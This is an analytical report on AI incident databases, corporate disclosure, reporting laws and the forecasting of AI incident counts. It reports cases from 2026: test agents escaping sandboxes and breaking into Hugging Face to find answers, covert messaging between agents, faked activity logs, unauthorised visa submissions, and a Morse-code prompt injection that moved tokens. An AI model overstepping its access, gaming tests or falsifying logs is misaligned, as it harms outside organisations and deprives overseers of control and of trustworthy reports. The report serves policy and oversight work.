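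Analysts would then need to know how many tasks the agents had run and what had nearly gone wrong. Nuclear regulators get this information because the law requires American plants to report such events and the NRC keeps inspectors on site. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". For AI, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining incidents by reference to the claims a company makes in a formal case that its system does not threaten national security. The definition would cover near misses and precursors, as definitions in other security-critical industries do. The paper acknowledges that it would also reward companies for claiming as little as possible, since fewer claims would mean fewer incidents to report.

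Even good data might cover too short a period. Wheatley and colleagues argue that the records of different reactors can be combined because most reactors belong to one generation, share a limited number of designs, and face similar dangers. They add that every major nuclear accident had a forerunner. AI companies replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors. Analysts could probably combine data on safeguards that stay the same across models, such as backups, but they would have less reason to assume that a new model will issue dangerous commands as often as the old one, or that an approver will spot its mistakes as easily.

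*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) attempts precursor analysis for humanoid robots, for which many of these problems are smaller. The researchers looked for warning signs such as unstable movement and errors of perception, and found that about 73% of accidents involved at least two of these signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. That figure can't be used to score a near miss, because it leaves out the times when the same signs appeared and no accident followed. The researchers also estimated that the probability of an accident is about 0.8 when three different signs coincide, which is the kind of number that precursor analysis needs. Engineers can check this estimate by watching more robots, because ordinary robot accidents are frequent enough to count. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, they could test the probability of each step leading to it, but not the estimated probability of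 the catastrophe itself.

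## What do the AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Most attempts to count AI failures start from four public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AIAAIC Repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. All four depend on what journalists, courts or the people affected have made public. Their methods for turning this material into records differ so much that the largest collection has more than ten times as many records as the smallest.

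### From news story to record

Someone submits a source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AIID, which stores it as a "report". A human editor then checks whether it describes an event already on file. If not, the editor creates a new incident and writes a short summary of what happened, who built and used the system, and who was harmed. Editors add later articles and lawsuits about the same event to that incident.

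*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The database records allegations without ruling on their truth, which is why so many of its titles include the word "reportedly".

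In March 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). By 27 July it held 1,597. In September the newest entry on its front page was number 1697, but the total is slightly lower because editors retire duplicates.

AIM is almost entirely automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model labels each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or neither. It then labels the articles one by one, and the group gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles and compares it with the ten most similar existing records to catch duplicates.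 OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of about 28 a day.

The AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also relies on people. Anyone can submit an incident through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check the submission against a user guide. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it includes ordinary algorithms and public controversies about them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the repository's records with the AIID's in September 2026 and got 2,872 incidents, so the repository must hold more than a thousand that the AIID lacks.

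MIT's tracker takes its incidents from the AIID instead of collecting its own. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model uses the AIID's reports to rate each incident for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Adding MIT's total to the AIID's would therefore count the same incidents twice.

| Database | Who selects and labels | What counts as one record | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
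| AIID | Editors, from submitted sources | An event, however many reports describe it | 1,597 (27 July 2026) |
| AIM | Language models, from grouped news stories | An incident or a hazard | About 19,533 (1 December 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Reviewers, from public sources | An incident or a controversy | 2,872 together with the AIID, after merging (September 2026) |
| MIT tracker | A language model, from AIID reports | An AIID incident | 1,366 (March 2026) |

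### Does an event without harm count?

The AIID includes events that caused no harm if something outside the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This counts as an incident, but it usually wouldn't if the robot had detected the problem and shut itself down, because a built-in safeguard would have prevented the harm. AIM uses the OECD's narrower definition, so it would label the first case a hazard rather than an incident. AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers events that cause or "potentially" cause harm.

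The AIID's rule keeps out trivial faults, but it also excludes some of the most useful evidence for precursor analysis. In the earlier example, an approver stops an AI agent from deleting a customer database. An analyst would want to score that event, but an AIID editor could reasonably leave it out.

The first 17 AIM entries for 1 December 2026 show how much a total depends on the definition of an incident. Six are hazards rather than realised harms, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe out asset values, a credit-rating agency's stress test, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Excluding hazards leaves 11 entries. Two of those appear to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and counting them once leaves ten.

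The effect is similarly large across the whole monitor. Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's records for realised harm, merged duplicates and set aside events that the AIID or AIAAIC already covered. That left 6,129 in September 2026. AIM's total two months later was three times as high, and growth in the meantime explains only about 2,000 of the difference. Collections that specialise in AI agents have the same problem. Only 184 of the 487 records described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) involve realised harm.

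### Sorting by cause or by harm

In March 2026 a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. The crash would count as property damage in a taxonomy based on harm, and as a perception failure in one based on cause. An insurer would want it classified by harm, but an engineer deciding what to fix would want it grouped with other perception failures, including any that injured someone or did no damage.

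The AIID hosts taxonomies that classify incidents by cause and by harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for, which technique it used and what went wrong technically, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". A taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorts incidents by harm and separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. MIT has a causal taxonomy, which covers who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional and when it arose, and a domain taxonomy, which has seven areas of risk and 24 subdivisions.

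Cause labels are harder to assign, because a news story about a crash seldom explains what went wrong in the software. Krawczyk and colleagues found that AIID editors fill in the optional taxonomy fields inconsistently, and Sidhu and colleagues write that no taxonomy covers the full database in practice. Language models are an obvious alternative, and the tests so far are encouraging. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label all their incidents and compared its labels with a human's on 100 of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.92. Agreement between Opus and a smaller Claude model was almost as high on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90), but lower on which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). MIT reports that its classifier agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree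 with each other.

High agreement shows that a model labels a news story much as a person would, but not that the story is accurate or complete. Two models from one company may also miss the same things. Some labels depend on what reporters were able to find out. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rules, a fake political video is "disinformation" if a campaign or a named group made it, but "false or misleading information" if it spread without an identified author.

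AIM's automatic labels can contradict the incident summaries. In November 2026 the monitor carried a police warning from Hyderabad about attacks using AI agents. The summary mentions "significant financial fraud", but the explanation classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

### How events go missing or get counted wrongly

Press attention determines most of what reaches the databases. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but growing coverage of AI could account for some of that rise. According to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. The falling share isn't evidence that AI is getting safer, because it also falls when newspapers write more about AI companies' products and profits.

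Allmendinger and colleagues warn that media-based records overrepresent large companies and the English-speaking world. A single editor's choice of where to search can also change the balance between countries. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concerned Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that some reports of manipulated election videos there prompted a deliberate search through older local coverage. The search improved the record, but someone who saw only the counts would think that Kosovo had suddenly become a centre of AI harm. Many other countries would presumably yield a similar number if an editor searched as thoroughly.

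Companies and users could fill some of the gaps by reporting incidents themselves, but *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both groups report too little.

Databases add some incidents late, so their counts for recent periods are too low. In October 2022, police arrested an officer from Kechi, Kansas, for using a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. The AIID didn't add the case until September 2026. In *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, Our World in Data warns that the figures for past years keep changing. An apparent fall in the latest year may disappear as editors add more incidents.

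Duplicates inflate the totals, especially in AIM. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. In November 2026, for example, AIM logged an incident when Australia announced an AI regulator, although the breach that prompted the announcement had happened in June. Under its rules, the AIID would add that news to the record of the original breach. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged records, they kept doubtful pairs apart because wrongly merging two incidents erases one of them, which they considered worse than leaving a duplicate.

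Grouping can also hide scale, because a simple count gives every incident equal weight. One AIID incident covers a scam network with 15,500 web domains, and another covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated system reportedly banned by mistake. Two delivery robots hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and each crash is recorded as a separate incident.

Some recorded AI incidents were not caused by AI. AIM lists a leak of Korean companies' account data from Anthropic as an AI incident, although the intruder got in through a flaw in another firm's software. The leak would probably fail the AIID's causal test, since Atherton and McGregor exclude data leaks that no AI component caused. Misuse is difficult to attribute because many records don't name any organisation that provided or deployed the system, including 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues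 collected.

None of the databases handles harm that builds up across many events. MIT says its severity scale does not capture losses such as the displacement of workers. The AIID generally treats a study of a broad pattern as an "issue" rather than an incident. AIM records parts of such harm. It logged 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard. No one could add up such records to estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated.

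### What companies tell their investors

The databases' largest gap may be events that only a company's own staff see. Staff can't rely on automated monitoring to find these events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about important risks and events, so their filings could in principle fill part of this gap. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether incidents that were already public appeared in these filings. They matched 307 of the AIID's incidents from 2019 to 2026 with 21 listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

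| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check whether their keyword search had missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the filings for 40 incidents in full and found none. They later decided that one of the three legal cases identified the incident clearly enough to belong in the first group, which would bring that group to five.

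Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had cost them money or led to formal legal action. The property firm Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its robotaxi business. An incident's severity had no detectable effect on whether companies disclosed it, but with only seven substantive disclosures, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

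These figures show that an analyst can't use securities filings to complete the record. They don't show that companies broke the law. A firm the size of Alphabet, which accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents, can reasonably decide that one bad chatbot answer doesn't matter to investors. The figures also don't show how many incidents companies keep secret, because the study began with incidents that the press had already found.

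Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample. Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 of 1,901 cases. Their filings mentioned the general type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A forecaster who relied on filings would therefore learn mainly about failures that are expensive for the company.

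### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without a measure of how much the systems are used. Suppose people gave AI agents 10 million tasks in one year and the databases recorded 100 failures, or 10 per million tasks. If people gave them 60 million tasks in a later year and the databases recorded 300 failures, the number of reports would have tripled, but the recorded rate would have halved to 5 per million.

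The real rate may have moved differently, since the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = tasks × failures per task × share of failures recorded

In the example, suppose the databases recorded 10% of failures in the first year, so there were 1,000 failures. The next table shows how many failures the 300 later reports would represent if that share had changed.

| Share recorded in the later year | Real failures in the later year | Real failures per million tasks |
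|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 3,000 | 50, down from 100 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 25, down from 100 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 100, no change |

The same 300 reports are consistent with a failure rate that has fallen by three-quarters and with one that hasn't fallen at all. In all three cases more people suffer a failure than before, so a falling rate would do little to reassure a regulator concerned with total harm.

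No public source gives the number of tasks AI systems perform, and tasks may not be the right unit for a failure rate. An agent that works for a day has far more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question. If people give AI longer jobs each year, failures per task could rise while failures per hour of work fall.

Aviation has had voluntary incident reporting for decades and still can't calculate failure rates from it. NASA runs the national scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which followed the crash of TWA Flight 514. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA states that these reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen overall or to establish a stable trend. Aviation's failure rates come from counts of accidents, which are hard to hide. The AI incident databases are much more like NASA's scheme than those counts, and most of their reports come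 from outsiders rather than the people operating the system.

### What the records can support

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. In November 2026 AIM recorded that Claude had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor recovered the files, but a company can no longer assume that an AI assistant with access to its documents would never delete them. Because the databases record allegations, anyone who relies on a single case should read its sources.

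Developers can also turn recorded incidents into good tests. In May 2026 someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. A developer can send encoded instructions to its own agent and see whether the agent obeys. Similarly, the maker of a delivery robot can test it in front of a glass bus shelter.

An analyst can compare years within one source if its methods stay the same. The AIID's editors have had more time to add incidents from older years, so the analyst could count only those added within a year of the event. The analyst could also leave out incidents found through special searches, such as the one on Kosovo. With AIM, the analyst should be wary of any trend that crosses November 2024, when the OECD replaced its classification method. The OECD is relabelling older records, but that won't recover stories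 that the news service never collected.

Shares are somewhat safer than totals, because a general rise in coverage affects every category. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides AIM's records into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage. But shares have to add up to 100%, so if reports of deepfakes double, the share for privacy breaches will fall even if the number of reports about them stays the same.

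## How did AI firms and regulators respond to the incidents of 2026?

From July 2026, several AI developers published reports of failures they had found in their own logs, which public databases rarely include. Most of these failures involved agents that reached real outside systems during tests. The disclosures changed how companies run tests and how many incidents there appear to be.

### The main events

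In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

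OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had warnings before the break-in. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and by late May a team had noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The managers who dealt with the crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. The break-in began within days. The warnings had not reached the people who needed them, as also happened before the TWA crash of 1974.

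OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case. Each time, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left it connected. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

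The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later documented 19 unsanctioned actions by an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed in August and Google in September that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

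In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
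|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16–21 July 2026 |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Six lesser incidents at OpenAI | From October 2025 | 16 September 2026 |
| A Claude model submits visa forms | May and August 2026 | October 2026 |
| A Claude model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip | July 2026 | October 2026 |

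### Tens of thousands of incidents

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relies on unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure covers anything a model did that an outside evaluator would consider a problem, such as getting around a safeguard, hijacking a website or trying to avoid a monitor. It includes both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. In some of those tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

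Mills adds that the companies do at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a small percentage of bad runs can be a very large number. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 1.3 million runs would produce about 20,000 attempts.

A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. In its July review, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Opus 5.5 attempted to escape about 350 times as often, but that figure includes failed attempts and comes from tests that Anthropic had designed so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. It therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is 350 times more dangerous.

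The total of tens of thousands is therefore of little use to a forecaster by itself. If the companies broke it down by type of behaviour, setting and outcome, and gave the number of runs of each kind, it could provide the large collection of near misses that precursor analysis of AI lacks.

### What the law required

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which must involve actual harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other cases, such as serious harm to property or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

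California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

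- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

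At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had examined that clause's conditions in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though the public evidence was inconclusive. They considered the condition about tests arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, since a break-in that injured nobody is far less severe than a disaster that kills dozens.

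KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the law differently, and their reading seems closer to the wording, which exempts only tests meant to elicit deception.

Two weeks after the hearing, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that their behaviour counted as deception, although the condition about catastrophic risk would still have to be met. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the law, that a company may need to investigate an incident before it knows whether it must report it.

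These laws also leave out many developers. The RAISE Act identifies the most powerful models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the law should consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite researchers in Toronto who showed that freely available models could drive a self-spreading computer worm.

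### Would better criteria have caught more incidents?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether eight criteria would identify the AI incidents that deserve an international response. They wrote the criteria themselves, borrowing from fields such as public health and finance, and applied them to ten incidents. They chose most of the incidents to cover the high-risk areas in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

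Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. They worked less well for harm that accumulates, such as the non-consensual sexualised images produced by the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so the criteria caught the problem only because one of them groups incidents with a common cause. SB 53 and the EU AI Act have no working equivalent of that criterion.

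Gomez and colleagues found other gaps in the two laws. Both usually apply only once harm is confirmed, but a developer that detects the theft of a model may never learn what the thief did with it. Some of the EU's tests, such as whether an incident breaches fundamental-rights law, are hard for a developer to apply to its own data. California's thresholds are easier to apply but very high, so a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them.

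Some harms never take the form of an incident. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling such harm as banks handle fraud, by measuring its usual level and escalating when it rises beyond a set tolerance. This would also give forecasters a regular series of comparable figures.

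The exercise shows how rules can miss incidents, but ten chosen cases can't show how often they would. The researchers also applied their own criteria and acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The breach would probably have met their criteria for escalation, since loss of developer control is enough even without confirmed harm.

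### What firms and governments changed

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also isolated its test environments more strictly, and paused some training while it made the changes. In September it paused training on its most capable models again.

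OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. Both results come from replaying or imitating an incident the company had already studied closely, so neither is an out-of-sample test.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It has since added monitoring, set security requirements for outside partners, and built new tests that resemble the incidents. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model that caused it, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One of the new monitors would have missed the original incident because it treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as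 evidence that nobody was at risk.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. This matters for forecasting because a reckless model may cause trouble in other settings even after the company fixes a misconfigured test environment.

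Companies have also begun to share more information. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process that lets any OpenAI employee flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. In August, several technology companies proposed SAFE, an exchange for reports about agents modelled on NASA's aviation scheme (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Axios, 2026).

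In October, after the visa disclosure, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on incidents during training and testing.

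The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The definition generally excludes cases in which an attacker manipulated the agent. The guidance also covers near misses, and under it companies should preserve evidence, investigate root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

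| Measure | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving actual harm | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Yes |
| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving developers' models | Worded as an order, but officials were still designing the reporting process in mid-October |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses | No |
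| OpenAI's disclosure process | Cases that employees flag | No |
| SAFE exchange | Incidents involving agents | No |

The binding laws have the narrowest definitions, and most of the measures that would cover a case like the Hugging Face incident are voluntary. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

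### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI's brief, published in September, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that occur during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. Under its proposals, developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace, and produce plans to fix what failed. Regulators would check that companies carried out those plans and would share the lessons across the industry.

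GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. How much these investigations can reveal depends on their terms. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. METR's later agreement with Anthropic gives METR wider access, but that access also depends on the company's consent.

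An obvious objection to mandatory reporting is the burden. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that overly broad duties can discourage reporting or flood a system with poor data. They recommend mandatory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, and voluntary reports for the rest. Companies face a similar problem internally because staff have to check large numbers of automatic alerts, as Sidhu and colleagues note. If regulators had required a separate report on each of 20,000 near misses, ten officials each reading ten reports a day would have needed 200 working days to read them all.

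Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report most events periodically and be allowed to combine and anonymise cases. A quarterly table of near misses by type would be much quicker to read than 20,000 reports and, if it included the number of runs, more useful for forecasting. The extra work may be modest, since many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, according to a note from the AI Incident Database.

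Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Fear of lawsuits already keeps many companies quiet, and Hoefer notes that regulators and prosecutors could also use a candid report against them. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and honestly. SAFE offers no such formal protection. Companies also worry about trade secrets, and Arnold and Llerena accept that any disclosure law needs clear rules on who may see a report.

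*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams. It finds that systems rarely combine learning from failures with punishing those responsible, because companies say less to a regulator that may fine them. This suggests splitting GovAI's proposals into at least two systems, a protected one for near misses and a mandatory one, which can lead to penalties, for serious harm. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its other reporting systems.

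### What the responses do to a forecast

Disclosures of these incidents surged from July 2026, but the incidents themselves date back to October 2025. Much of the surge came from companies searching old logs after the Hugging Face breach, and it would have appeared even if the failure rate had been constant for a year.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls, and warned that silence from the others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta and Google made disclosures within about two months.

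Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts (the logs of its models' runs), so it missed the fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before, and found the four known cases again but no others as severe. This is good evidence that there weren't dozens more, but weaker evidence that there were none, because a method with only a 50% chance of catching each case would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time.

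The wider search also shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The four cases involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched, compared with the earlier figure of 1 in 23,500. The lower rate is misleading because many of the added transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

New safeguards make past incidents less representative of future ones. If OpenAI's hundredfold estimate were accurate, agents with the usual protections would carry out about one attack for every 100 by agents without them. But OpenAI measured this on a single hacking test, and the old rate could still apply wherever a company turns the protections off. A lack of new incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests just after 23 July would reflect only the pause in testing.

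An analyst could correct for much of this with a dated log of changes to reporting rules, searches and safeguards. Suppose a company's agents perform the same number of tasks each quarter, and the company reviews a random share of them:

| Quarter | What changed | Share reviewed | Incidents reported | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 5% | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | The company reviews more tasks | 50% | 100 | 200 |
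| 3 | A new safeguard stops 70% of failures | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | The rules also count attempts that the safeguard stopped | 50% | 100 | 60 |

Failures have fallen by 70% over the year, although the reports alone suggest that the problem has grown tenfold. With the log, the analyst can divide each count by the share reviewed and leave out the stopped attempts in the last quarter. The analyst would also know that the rate from the first two quarters would apply again only if someone removed the safeguard.

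The log needs to record exactly what changed and which systems it affected. For example, under its new disclosure process, OpenAI leans towards publishing incidents even when their importance is unclear, so its counts before and after 16 September 2026 aren't comparable. Extending SB 53 to models in training would cause a similar break in California's figures.

Even with a complete log, companies can misjudge how often failures occur if they don't choose at random which tasks to review. After a breach, they look first where they expect to find trouble. If they review the riskiest 5% of tasks and find ten failures, multiplying by 20 will greatly overstate the total. Analysts can make better estimates in aviation, where a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported. An analyst who sees 910 reports can therefore infer about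 1,000 collisions. AI companies could make similar estimates if they fully reviewed a small random sample of runs every quarter, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

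## Can the number of AI incidents be forecast?

Companies don't yet publish random samples of their agents' runs, so most people who want to forecast AI incidents have to work from public records. In November 2025, a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict how many incidents it would record each year through 2030. The median forecasts were 302 for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030.

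### A curve fitted to yearly totals

The team used *Poisson regression*, a standard method for counts. It assumes that each year has an expected number of incidents and that they occur independently of one another, so the actual number varies around the expected one by chance. The regression estimates how the expected number changes over time. In its simplest form:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year

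Because of the logarithm, each extra year multiplies the expected number of incidents by the same factor, e^b. The team's median forecasts grow by about 44.5% a year, so b is about 0.37. That growth adds 136 incidents between 2025 and 2026 but 584 between 2029 and 2030. Constant percentage growth always produces an exponential curve, so the steep climb towards 2030 follows from the choice of formula and isn't a separate finding about AI.

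The full model lets the growth rate change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and gives recent years more weight. Because 2025 was unfinished, the team estimated its total from the incidents recorded so far and the share of a year's incidents that the database had usually recorded by the same month. A second model divided each total among seven areas of risk. Its forecast for 2030 was highest for malicious use, at 691 incidents.

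### Three test years

The team tested the model by fitting it to earlier data and predicting the following year. It compared these predictions with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by the average recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | About 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
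| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

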